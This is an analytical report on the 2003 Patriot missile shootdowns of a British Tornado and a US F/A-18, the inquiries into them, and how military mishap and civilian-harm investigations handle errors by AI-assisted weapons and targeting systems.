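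The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force (RAF) Board of Inquiry. At 2.48 am local time on 23 March, an RAF Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The pilot had just begun to descend and was at 17,938 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the jet.

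The descending jet's track met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's transmissions. The crew therefore saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, but the jet's transponder did not reply. The crew fired in self-defence, and their missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

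The RAF Board wrote that the crew had about one minute to decide, but Hawley puts it at less than ten seconds. They may have been timing different intervals, though neither source explains its figure. The difference affects how much could be expected of the crew, because in a minute they might have asked another unit about the track, but in ten seconds they could do little except accept or reject the symbol. The Board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

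Several safeguards should have prevented the shot. The first was the Tornado's encrypted IFF reply, known as Mode 4. The Board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not show in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the equipment before engine start, and the navigator had checked his switches at the appropriate times, but there was no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any challenge during the mission. The crew could use the procedures for an aircraft with failed IFF only if they knew about the failure.

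Mode 1, an unencrypted code used by all coalition aircraft, could have served as a backup, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The Board thought this might explain the missing codes. The crew also lacked a wider picture of the airspace as a result, which might have helped them recognise a friendly jet. One late shipment may therefore have weakened two safeguards that seem independent. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) concludes that the battery was left with a single means of identification, which failed.

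The Tornado's route was another missed chance to prevent the shootdown. The crew flew at the published speed and height for returning aircraft, but the people who wrote the procedures had not considered where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles could reach.

### The F/A-18

After the first shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that batteries therefore left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

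On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track, which the software reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's control centre, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. He either did not know they were in that mode or forgot it under pressure.

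The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears its target and destroys the target by colliding with it. There was no ballistic missile, so the interceptor homed in on White's jet, which happened to be there.

Hawley doesn't say how long the tactical director had, but ballistic missiles usually leave very little time. The standby rule should have given him a chance to decide, but the order that made a launcher ready also authorised it to fire. The last safeguard was to abort the interceptor in flight. An Army board of inquiry thought there was enough evidence to do so and recommended reprimanding the tactical director. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

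US Central Command, which ran the war, described the error differently. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the command's investigation found two Patriot batteries had misidentified the jet itself as an Iraqi missile, though the public summary did not explain why. In 2007, Hawley also described the F/A-18 as misclassified, before giving the fuller account of a false track in 2017.

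The two versions call for different fixes. If the software misclassified a real aircraft, engineers could tighten its criteria or improve IFF. If it tracked something that did not exist, even a perfect transponder on White's jet might have made no difference, and the battery needed a way to check its radar against another sensor.

The false track was probably not an isolated fault. The AI Incident Database, a collection of reports on failures of automated systems, reproduces a journalist's account of crews seeing ballistic missiles that did not exist or were actually American aircraft. A technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran into one command post shouting at the operators not to shoot. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported that a Patriot radar had also locked on to an American F-16 on 24 March. In this third incident, the pilot mistook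 the battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

### Faults in the design

The RAF Board thought the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were much too broad. Engineers had based them on the many types available worldwide, but the battery faced only the weapons Iraq was known to have. Because the criteria were written rules, engineers could tighten them, but this repair would not work on a neural network.

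The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly in the war. Training exercises had exposed the same weakness, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. An aircraft's failure to answer an IFF query was therefore weak evidence that it was hostile. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so if one in a hundred had failed to answer, there would have been about 410 such friendly flights, compared with the nine ballistic missiles that Patriot units engaged.

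Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. An engineer at the prime contractor told him that they had adapted Safeguard's engagement logic for Patriot. But Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and tracks are harder to interpret. Its automatic mode was also mostly all or nothing, giving operators few points at which to influence an engagement. Hawley's complaint that requirements and designs become fixed too early resembles Ding's theory of software acquisition.

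The misclassification problem was only partly a latent design flaw, because testers had found it. According to Hawley, the Army assumed that operators would compensate for known classification errors but never tested this assumption.

### A setting chosen for a different war

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. Engineers later upgraded the system to engage short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to control every step. Crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near-fratricides in that war, but no Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft. He thinks the Army became complacent after the war.

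In 2003 Patriot was assigned to missile defence but not air defence, though units could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation would be needed against heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to this war, in which friendly aircraft flew over 4,000 sorties for every ballistic missile engaged.

This is an extreme case of the base-rate problem. Suppose that Patriot wrongly engages two aircraft in every 41,000 friendly sorties. If it also engages nine real missiles during those sorties, two of its 11 engagements are wrong. If it engages 900 real missiles instead, only two of 902 are wrong, or about one in 450, even though the software's error rate per sortie is the same. With only nine real missiles, keeping wrong engagements down to one in a hundred would require an error rate of no more than one in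 about 450,000 sorties.

Commanders still had a good reason to choose automatic mode, because a slow response to a real ballistic missile could have killed many people. They misjudged its suitability when they relied on it among so many friendly aircraft without stronger protection against mistakes. The panel wanted safe return corridors for aircraft, and the RAF Board criticised the rules of engagement for letting a crew fire at a misclassified friendly aircraft in self-defence.

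Other decisions made above the crews' level added to the danger. Someone allowed a battery to operate without its communications equipment, and airspace planners did not coordinate their routes closely enough with the missile units. The standby rule was a sensible response to the first shootdown, but it depended on everyone remembering which mode the batteries were in. A short rehearsal with a false track might have exposed the problem.

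### Crews trained to trust

The RAF Board found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats, with little attention to Iraq's weapons or to recognising false alarms. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) reports that the Army's board criticised "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

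Drills work well for teaching crews to set up a launcher, because the steps come in a fixed order, but fighting an air battle has no such order. An operator has to notice that a track looks odd, think of explanations and choose what to check next. Hawley and colleagues warn that a trainee could pass every task and still not understand the battle as a whole. They cite an estimate that a novice at any complex activity needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert.

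Few operators could build that much experience. Hawley writes that after 1991 the Army reduced operator training and the experience level of its crews. Units also placed inexperienced people in key positions in the control vans. Since Patriot's main job was now missile defence, crews probably had little practice sorting out ambiguous aircraft tracks, a skill the automation was already making less familiar.

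Central Command concluded that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Hawley thinks the crews in both shootdowns did as they had been trained. The F/A-18 case is less clear, because NBC News reported that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, without saying which ones. Both accounts could be true if the crew's training differed from the written procedure, but the published findings don't settle the question.

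Out-of-procedure use is a poor explanation for the Tornado shootdown, at least, because the procedure itself was part of the fault. The Army had approved it, but no test had shown that crews trained this way could catch the software's errors under these conditions, so its use was not fully validated. Following it more strictly would have led to the same shot. The Army had in effect been teaching its crews automation bias, which the West Point experiment measured in cadets.

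### Hawley's "undisciplined automation"

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how crews could become alert at the right time after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army Research Laboratory assigned the question to John Hawley. The shootdowns had not surprised Hawley, who had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper about using Patriot in automatic mode.

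Vane already had the details of the incidents and wanted to know how his branch had reached a point where they were almost inevitable. Hawley began his answer with "undisciplined automation", which occurs when designers automate functions, and users adopt the automation, without due regard for human performance. This is essentially what Parasuraman and Riley called abuse.

In Patriot's case, the operators' job became whatever the software could not handle. Designers and testers paid little attention to what these leftover tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train people for them. They also did not work out how this division of work affected the combined reliability of the machine and crew. The software had known errors, but the crews did not know about them and belonged to an organisation with great faith in its technology. These conditions, along with rote training and inexperience,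 led the crews to over-rely on the system. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, because many of the decisions behind these problems had been made years earlier.

Hawley's best-known claim is that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic. Suppose the software recommends 100 engagements and ten are wrong. A crew that rejects eight of those ten changes the outcome, while a crew that accepts all 100 gets the same result as having no crew. Both crews formally exercise human control. Hawley writes that officials have often treated little more than "a warm body" at the controls as enough to meet the requirement for "positive human control".

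The claim fits the Tornado shootdown well, since the crew had to decide whether to fire and accepted the software's classification. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the weakness was more basic because the tactical director did not intend to make that decision at all. A better-trained officer might have remembered the mode, but a separate command for firing would have protected the jet even if he forgot.

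The claim probably goes too far as a general description of Patriot crews in 2003. The journalist's account of false tracks suggests that people sometimes held fire, or that somebody stopped them from firing. Hawley also weakens his case for training when he writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise automation. If even good crews are poor at this job, longer courses will have limited benefit.

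### Four inquiries with different questions

The official accounts agree on many facts but give them different weight, largely because each body had to answer a different question.

| Inquiry | Question | Evidence | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAF Board of Inquiry (Ministry of Defence) | Why the Tornado was lost | Wreckage, flight recorder, British and American witnesses | Eight contributory factors, five of them about Patriot |
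| US Central Command (American Forces Press Service; NBC News) | What happened, and whether soldiers followed procedure | Evidence shared with the RAF Board on the Tornado; few details published | IFF failure for the Tornado; misidentification for the F/A-18 |
| Defense Science Board | What Patriot and its planned successor should learn from the war | Briefings from the Army, Air Force, other agencies and manufacturers | IFF, poor links between systems, and a largely automatic way of operating |
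| Army Research Laboratory (Hawley) | How the air defence branch came to this point | Board reports, interviews and observation of training | Undisciplined automation and inadequate expertise |

Official accounts of the Tornado shootdown differ in how much weight they give to the aircraft's transponder failure. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that Central Command officials attributed the misidentification to that failure and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. Nobody faced charges or discipline. The RAF Board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot, so the failure was a but-for cause. But it counted the failure as one of eight factors, along with Patriot's criteria, training and rules of engagement. Caplin (2004), then a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was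 to blame.

The RAF Board's account is the best public evidence on the Tornado because it sets out the physical findings and explains where they are uncertain. The Board's remit did not include the F/A-18 or twenty years of Patriot development. Hawley covers that history in detail, but he was defending a warning he gave in 1992, which is a reason for some caution. His account is not entirely self-serving, since he admits that his own field's formal assessments of Patriot failed to discuss effective supervision or the need for greater expertise.

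Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18, partly because its commander, General John Abizaid, had asked for a review, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

The four accounts are not independent, because Hawley's team read the earlier boards' reports, the Army briefed the Defense Science Board, and the RAF and American investigators shared evidence. Their agreement that crews trusted the system too much is still persuasive, because it matches how the Army trained the crews. It would be more persuasive if the full reports by the Army and the Defense Science Board were not classified.

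### What two fratricides in 11 engagements can support

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two, or 18 per cent, were fratricides, a rate Hawley calls unacceptable. With so few engagements, the percentage is very imprecise. If the engagements were independent trials with a constant chance of error, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 per cent. They were not really independent, since they took place in one war and commanders changed the procedure after the first shootdown.

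The choice of denominator makes an even larger difference. Two losses in 41,000 coalition sorties is about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so the rate per observation would be lower still. The 18 per cent figure is useful to an officer judging how far to trust a decision to fire, but a pilot assessing the danger of one flight needs the rate per sortie.

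All these figures leave out occasions when a crew held fire. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a Central Command spokesperson as saying that units did not fire at six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were likely to land. Nobody seems to have published a count of the false tracks that crews rejected, and without one we cannot tell how often people prevented a fratricide.

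The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". It judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and no attacking ballistic missile caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. With only nine engagements, however, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate would be about 28 per cent even if all had succeeded. The board acknowledged that the Iraqi missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds had in 1991, though it thought their short range made them somewhat demanding targets.

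The verdict and Hawley's 18 per cent are compatible, because Patriot may have been both very good at destroying missiles and dangerous to the aircraft around it. Two cases are too few to estimate how often it will shoot down friendly aircraft in another war, but their details show how it could happen. Similar errors occurred in tests before and after the war, which is the best evidence that the problem was not just bad luck.

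### What the Army changed

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, imposed the first restriction. It withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence, and they launched no more missiles in the campaign. The restriction made friendly aircraft safer but put the people Patriot was protecting at risk, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask another service for permission to fire. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that needed a response, so the arrangement was not tested during the war.

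The head of RAF Strike Command recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and modifying the Tornado so that every kind of IFF failure triggered a cockpit warning. These changes address the fault that the crew could not see, regardless of any changes the Army made to Patriot.

The Army developed new software and tested it in 2006 with a battalion-level fire coordination centre, which would let more people see the battle before a launch. Hawley's team attended the test, where fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network links, were still far too common. An Army evaluation found that operators needed more training to use the software than the training standard provided. Hawley describes enormous pressure to approve the release anyway and fix the problems later. Programme managers had to produce a plan for correcting faulty equipment,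 but the evaluators had no authority to demand a plan for fixing training from the commands responsible for it.

By 2017, Hawley reported real improvements. The Army accepted that Patriot was not always right and had increased oversight of decisions to fire. Trainees worked through incidents like those of 2003 and learned to query the system about a track before believing it. The Air Force still held the authority to fire.

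But courses were not much longer, and most of the new material was added to the old curriculum. Routine Army postings still moved operators out of the control van before they became really proficient. In tests of software upgrades, crews kept making the kinds of mistakes that had killed the three airmen, especially when a test departed from its script and they faced a situation they had not trained for.

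## Who investigates military mishaps and what evidence survives

If an American air defence crew shot down a friendly jet today, two separate teams would investigate. One would try to prevent a repeat and could promise witnesses confidentiality, while the other would collect evidence for discipline, lawsuits and the public. If the crew mistakenly killed civilians instead, the case would probably go to a different programme, which the Pentagon has been cutting.

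### Safety and legal investigations

The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011, amended 2019) sets the basic rules for American forces. Each service adds its own, such as the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021).

The sole purpose of a safety investigation is to prevent mishaps. In aviation cases, friendly-fire cases and others that involve complex systems, investigators can promise a witness confidentiality. They must make the promise explicitly, record it, and make it only when they need it to get frank evidence. It covers only what the witness tells them, so if the witness repeats the same facts to someone else, that second account is not protected.

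The board's analysis, including its findings on cause, is also privileged. Nobody may use it to discipline a soldier or decide a claim for damages, and the public cannot obtain it through a freedom of information request. In Congress, only the chairs and senior minority members of the two armed services committees may read it during a briefing.

A service's safety centre can release a report once it has removed everything that identifies the mishap. It must withhold the report if the mishap is so well known that removing names and dates would not disguise it. The public is therefore least likely to see a safety board's view of what caused the best-known mishaps, at least for the first 30 years. After that, officials may release the findings.

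Legal investigators gather facts and preserve evidence for litigation, claims, discipline and public disclosure. The services must hold a legal investigation after any on-duty mishap that kills someone, and whenever they expect a lawsuit, disciplinary action or strong public interest. Nobody may serve on both the safety and legal investigations of the same mishap. Safety investigators give legal investigators physical evidence and plain facts but withhold privileged testimony. Air Force commanders may not use a safety report to decide whether to open a legal investigation.

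The separation encourages candour, but it can distort what the public learns. Suppose the drone crew skipped its thermal check. A crew member might admit this to a safety investigator who has promised confidentiality, but not to a legal investigator. The published account could then overstate the software's role. It could also understate it, because legal investigators usually find it easier to establish that somebody broke a rule than that a neural network has a flaw.

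Army legal investigations usually follow Army Regulation 15-6. A commander appoints an investigating officer and sets the questions. The officer makes findings based on the greater weight of the evidence and recommends action, and the commander can accept or reject the recommendations. If the commander asks only whether the crew followed procedure, the officer may never examine whether the system suited the job.

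Air Force accident boards are also legal investigations. The U.S. Air Force's *Aerospace and Ground Accident Investigations* (2015) applies two federal statutes to boards that investigate aircraft accidents. The statutes require most of a board's members to come from outside the unit that had the accident, and they bar courts from treating the board's opinion on the cause as evidence.

A British service inquiry covers much of what American forces divide between two investigations. For serious accidents, the head of the Defence Safety Authority convenes a panel to find causes and make recommendations, but not to assign blame. The Watchkeeper inquiry published far more detail than most American safety boards can, including the height at which the software would accept a false landing and the crew's failure to seek the manufacturer's advice.

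| Inquiry | Who convenes it | What it may conclude | Testimony | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US safety investigation | The service or services involved | Causes and ways to prevent a repeat | Protected where investigators promise confidentiality | Plain facts and sometimes a report with identifying details removed |
| Army Regulation 15-6 investigation | A commander | Facts, responsibility and recommended action | Not privileged | Sometimes a redacted report |
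| Air Force accident board | A senior Air Force commander | Facts and usually an opinion on the cause | Not privileged | Usually a report |
| US civilian-harm assessment | A combatant command | Whether US forces harmed civilians, and lessons | Outside the safety privilege | Varies by command |
| UK service inquiry | For serious accidents, the head of the Defence Safety Authority | Causes and recommendations, but not blame | Generally not usable against the witness in disciplinary or criminal proceedings | Usually a redacted report |

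### Friendly fire, combat losses and mistaken strikes

The Pentagon defines a mishap as an unplanned event that damages its property or injures its people, or in which its activities harm other people or their property. Officials first ask whether an event caused death, injury, illness or damage, and then whether anyone intended that outcome. If someone did, the event is not a mishap. Harm that an enemy inflicts directly is also excluded.

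The instruction explicitly counts friendly fire as a mishap, even though the crew meant to destroy its target. The definition covers friendly forces killed or wounded, by mistake or accident, by others who are fighting an enemy or firing at what they take to be one. Both Patriot shootdowns fit this definition, and every such case now requires both a safety investigation and a legal one.

The service that suffers most of the loss normally leads the safety investigation. For a shootdown like Lieutenant White's, that would be the Navy, although the Army would hold the battery's data. The combatant commander can choose a different service. He also convenes the legal investigation and endorses the safety report before it goes to a safety centre, and he can propose changes to the list of causes in his endorsement. This is awkward if one likely cause is a mode or pace that his own headquarters chose.

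Most combat losses are not investigated as mishaps. Losing a drone to enemy fire does not count as a mishap. Under the Air Force's rules, neither does losing one because a commander deliberately accepted the risk for the sake of the operation. For these accepted losses, a safety office emails the service's chief of safety the date, a short account and the name of whoever accepted the risk. The exemption saves investigators from studying expected losses, but it also hides some suitability misjudgements. If a commander sends ten drones into fog expecting to lose two and loses six, nobody has to find out whether he misjudged the odds or the software had a fault.

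Cheap drones can also escape close study because each loss costs too little. The office that manages a system must analyse the hazards that contributed to a mishap if the mishap involves the system's design or use and is in one of the two most serious classes. In the 2019 text, these classes start at $500,000 of damage, a permanent disability or three people in hospital. The loss of a crewed aircraft is automatically in the top class, whatever it cost, but the loss of a small or medium drone is not. A force could lose many $100,000 drones to the same software fault without any one loss triggering that analysis.

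The rules never mention mistaken strikes on civilians, though their definition of a mishap is broad enough to cover a family killed by an American missile. If a crew destroys a house in the belief that it is a command post, officials could reasonably call the harm intentional or unintentional, because the crew meant to destroy the house but not to kill a family. The rules make a special provision for friendly fire but none for civilians, so their drafters probably expected another process to handle civilian deaths. The strike on the school in Minab is this kind of case, and the inquiry into it was still unpublished in late October.

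Whether an AI-assisted targeting error enters the mishap system therefore depends mainly on who is hurt. If software labels an allied convoy as hostile and a crew fires on it, two investigations follow. If the software mislabels a clinic, the case will probably go to a civilian-harm assessment, perhaps with a command investigation. If the missile hits empty desert, the error is at most a near miss, and each service decides how to treat near misses.

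Even recorded errors may be hard to find later. Services must file mishaps under physical categories such as aviation, weapons and ground, so a missile fired on bad software advice would appear under weapons. They must also sort human errors by a common scheme, but the instruction sets out no similar scheme for software errors. An analyst looking for patterns would therefore find it much easier to count mishaps involving tired operators than those involving faulty classifications by software.

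### The records an investigator needs

To judge an AI system's part in a mishap, investigators need records from the machine, its users and its testers.

| Record | How it helps to confirm or exclude a cause |
|---|---|
| Software and model version | If the unit was running a version that nobody had tested, earlier test results are weak evidence. If it was running the tested version and the output was wrong in tested conditions, a latent design flaw becomes more likely. |
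| Inputs, such as video, radar tracks and database entries | Unfamiliar terrain or sensor angles point to distribution shift. An out-of-date database entry points to a flaw in the data. |
| Outputs and confidence, as displayed | A correct output makes a classification fault unlikely, though the layout may still have misled the user. |
| Mode settings and who chose them | An unauthorised change by the crew points to out-of-procedure use. A mode ordered from above may point to suitability misjudgement. |
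| User actions, with times | These can confirm or exclude a skipped check. A few seconds for every target may also point to a commander's quota. |
| Test reports | These establish whether the use was validated and whether testers already knew of the fault. |
| TTPs in force that day | Investigators cannot establish a departure from procedure without the exact version that the crew had. |

These records are most useful together. Suppose the drone's log shows a box labelled "tank" at 09:14:00 and the crew's approval three seconds later. That day's procedures required a thermal check, which takes longer than three seconds, so the crew left validated use. But if the same log shows 200 approvals at that speed across four crews, the commander's quota may well be a cause.

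Investigators can't establish what the commander believed from the records in the table alone. They also need his orders, the briefing slides and whatever summary of the tests he read. These are ordinary office documents, and it may not occur to anyone to preserve them after an accident that seems to be a software problem.

Records also have to be precise enough to show what went wrong. Data from the *Vincennes* did not show whether a crew member confused range with altitude or looked up the wrong aircraft. A recording of each screen and key press might have shown which happened.

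A confidence score is difficult to interpret without a required level to compare it with. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the Joint Staff had not set the levels of certainty that commanders need before they treat a target as positively identified. The Joint Staff replied that its task had been only to standardise the terminology. An investigator who learns that a screen displayed 90 per cent still has no common standard for judging whether that was enough to fire.

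### Why the records go missing

Sometimes nobody recorded the information investigators need. A decision-support system may save the final target list but not the alternatives it displayed, or save an approval but not how long the user spent on it. Engineers usually design logs for fixing faults, so the logs may describe a crash in detail but contain nothing about a confident wrong answer.

Model updates can erase evidence of what caused a mishap. If a unit receives a new model every week and investigators arrive after 60 days, eight newer versions may have replaced the one they need. Hegseth's 30-day rule for new commercial models makes this more likely. Investigators also need the old model's settings, the wording of the request and the database as it was at the time, because the model's answer may also have depended on these.

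Contractors may own the rest of the evidence. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally et al., 2020), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, reported that proprietary claims had already prevented testers from seeing how several otherwise transparent systems worked. It recommended that testers obtain rights to a system's decision-making software, its learning processes and the data it generates. Accident investigators need the same rights, especially when a company runs the model on its own computers and holds the only logs.

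The safety privilege limits what a contractor's engineers can learn about a mishap. The contractor must sign a non-disclosure agreement before it can see privileged safety information, and it can see confidential witness statements only if it is working directly on the investigation. The engineers who could best explain a strange output may therefore never learn what the crew thought it meant.

Classification mainly affects outsiders, since the services can give investigators the right clearance. Outsiders cannot check the investigators' reasoning. For example, they cannot consult the classified Army report on the Patriot shootdowns to find out what the battery that shot down the F/A-18 saw.

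Finally, an AI system may not repeat its mistake when investigators test it. Rule-based software like Watchkeeper's gives the same answer if they restore the same inputs and internal state, and an image recogniser with fixed weights nearly always does too. A language model often chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a different answer. Suppose a model recommends the wrong building in one run out of 20. If investigators repeat the request ten times, they have a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, chance of never seeing the error. They would need 59 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A few clean replays are therefore very weak evidence that the model was not at fault, and only a record of the original output can establish what it recommended.

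### Built-in recording

Porter and colleagues proposed a built-in infrastructure for recording data, or BIRD. Each system would record data about itself as it worked, and a secure network would collect the data, store it and pass it to the people who need it. Testers currently lack access to much of what happens on exercises and real missions. With BIRD, they could learn from those events, commanders could use the results in their decisions, and developers could improve every copy of a system already in service.

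They proposed the idea mainly to make systems easier to certify. It would be just as useful to accident investigators, because the recording would already exist when the mishap happened, without anyone having to decide to save it. Investigators could also compare the fatal mission with hundreds of uneventful ones. If crews had skipped the thermal check on nearly all of them, skipping it would look like the unit's normal practice rather than one crew's lapse.

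The study defines AI and autonomy broadly, as anything that uses information about its environment to make decisions within a specific task. These decisions include defining the current situation, so software that labels a building as a barracks would need a recorder even if a person fires the weapon.

A small drone's limited storage and weak radio link restrict how much it can record or transmit, and an enemy who recovers the wreck might recover the log too. A complete log would let investigators put the same images through the same model and change one feature at a time, such as the dust behind a vehicle. They cannot run this test without the images, though even a complete log would not explain why a neural network gave a particular answer.

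### Incident repositories

An accident board studies one event, but some causes can be found only by comparing several. Suppose five strikes in different regions hit the wrong building, and each inquiry blames the local crew. If all five crews relied on the same out-of-date database, nobody will notice until somebody compares the five files.

The Pentagon has planned repositories of military AI incidents, but it is unclear whether any are in regular use. The public AI Incident Database is no substitute because it relies largely on news reports, which seldom include logs, software versions or test results.

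A repository would also depend on units recognising that AI was involved. Porter and colleagues report that when the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked weapons and equipment programmes whether they used AI, none said they did, although the centre itself had counted several hundred. Worries about budgets or politics may partly explain this. If programme managers will not identify their systems as AI in peacetime, a unit that has just killed someone by mistake is unlikely to do so.

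### The civilian-harm programme

In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted an action plan on civilian harm, with 11 objectives and 133 actions to be finished by the end of September 2025. Combatant commands were to set up cells to assess reports of harm, supported by a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. A shared data platform would store records of incidents in a standard form.

None of the 11 objectives was fully complete by the deadline. The inspector general's office, which reported on 13 May 2026, judged that seven were mostly complete by February 2025, though an appendix to its report lists only six. That month, the acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army separately proposed eliminating the centre or cutting it heavily. By April 2026 Hegseth had not announced a decision, but much of the programme had stopped. The Army had ended funding for the data platform, the steering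 committee no longer met, and many of the specialists had left or moved to other jobs.

The cuts were one of several reasons. Commands had struggled to hire qualified people, and the committee took until December 2024 to assign responsibility for each action. The main text of the inspector general's report describes the data platform as on track for use in October 2025, but the appendix records that testers had found it unusable. More money might have fixed the platform, though probably not by October.

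Even before the cuts, few commands had practised using their assessment cells, and the cells' staff lacked training. The Joint Staff had not set minimum standards, such as a list of questions to answer and sources to consult. An assessor could therefore complete a case without asking whether software had suggested the target. With fewer specialists and no shared platform, the commands are now less able to notice this omission or compare cases.

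Pentagon officials dispute parts of this. The Joint Staff says the department already complies with federal law on civilian harm. Elbridge Colby, the Under Secretary for Policy, said the department did not need a plan to ensure compliance and pointed out that the centre still had full-time staff. The inspector general's office replied that the law requires much more than a centre with staff and a designated senior official, and left both of its recommendations open.

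Critics have described the findings more strongly than the inspector general did. The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires. In a July letter to Hegseth, Crow and Warren (2026), two Democratic members of Congress, wrote that the department no longer had the personnel and capabilities to comply with the law, whereas the inspector general said it did not have all of them. The difference matters because a reduced programme can still investigate some cases, though the inspector general did not measure how many.

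There is some evidence of the effect in the Iran war. The Intercept (2026) reported in May that the top American commander for the war had dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said that his forces had no means to corroborate reports of certain strikes. His statement does not prove that the cuts were responsible, since forces without people on the ground have always found such reports hard to check. Central Command's records were also already weak in 2021, when the inspector general's office found that the command could not show that its subordinate commands were following policy because its casualty files were incomplete.

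According to a new report described by The Intercept (2026) in July, the civilian protection centre had scrapped its database of civilian-harm records and was developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. The assistant could help a small staff sort many allegations. But if it relies on the same database as the targeting software, it may repeat the error that caused the strike.

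## How investigators tell the three causes apart

An investigator who has every log, order and test report must still interpret them. Five questions help, and they work best in a fixed order. A broken rule is usually the easiest thing to find, so an investigator who starts with the crew may never examine the role of the commander or the designer.

### Five questions in order

Investigators should begin by asking what use testing had validated, because they cannot say that anyone exceeded the limits until they know what the limits were. They compare the test conditions one by one with those on the day of the mishap, including terrain, light, height, software version, time per decision and how common real targets were. Suppose the drone crew was flying at 1,200 metres over open farmland in daylight, which is within the written limits. If tanks made up a tenth of the vehicles in the tests but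 only a hundredth of those on the farmland, the test results were still a poor guide to how many boxes would be wrong.

Investigators next ask what the tactics, techniques and procedures required and whether the crew had trained on them. A crew that skipped a thermal check may have known the rule and broken it, or may never have been taught it. *Integrating Safety into Cybersecurity Test and Evaluation* (Lilienthal, 2023) describes four kinds of violation, drawn from the psychologist James Reason. Routine violations are those that colleagues, and often supervisors, accept as normal. People commit situational violations when a rule doesn't seem to work where they are, and exceptional violations when they face something new and don't think through the consequences. Optimising violations trade safety for another goal, such as speed. If a whole unit skips the check, the violation is routine,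 and punishing one crew will probably change very little.

The third question is whether the system behaved as specified. If it did, the designers may still be at fault, because the specification may be wrong. Watchkeeper's software registered a touchdown while the aircraft was still in the air, under exactly the conditions its engineers had specified. With a machine-learning model, investigators may not be able to tell from a single event whether it behaved as specified. The drone's specification allows one false box per flying hour, so one box round a tractor is consistent with it. Investigators have to run the model on many similar images. If it boxes 2 per cent of tractors in the test footage and 40 per cent of tractors in dusty fields at harvest time, they have found a condition that the testers missed.

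Investigators then ask who chose the task, mode and pace, and what those people had been told. A commander who read "90% accurate" on a slide misjudged the system, while one who knew about the tractors and sent the drone anyway accepted a risk, perhaps for a good reason. The crew was in the same position in both cases, but the remedies differ. Investigators can trace the test results up the chain of command to the last person who saw them with their conditions attached.

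Finally, investigators can ask whether a well-trained crew following the procedures would have had the same accident. Reason recommended a similar "substitution test" for deciding whether an individual deserves blame. Investigators could put ten crews from other units in a simulator, with the same workload and no hint of the outcome. If six of them report the tractor as a tank, the original crew's mistake was a normal one for that system. If none does, the crew's conduct or training probably mattered, although with only ten trials the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate would still be about 26 per cent.

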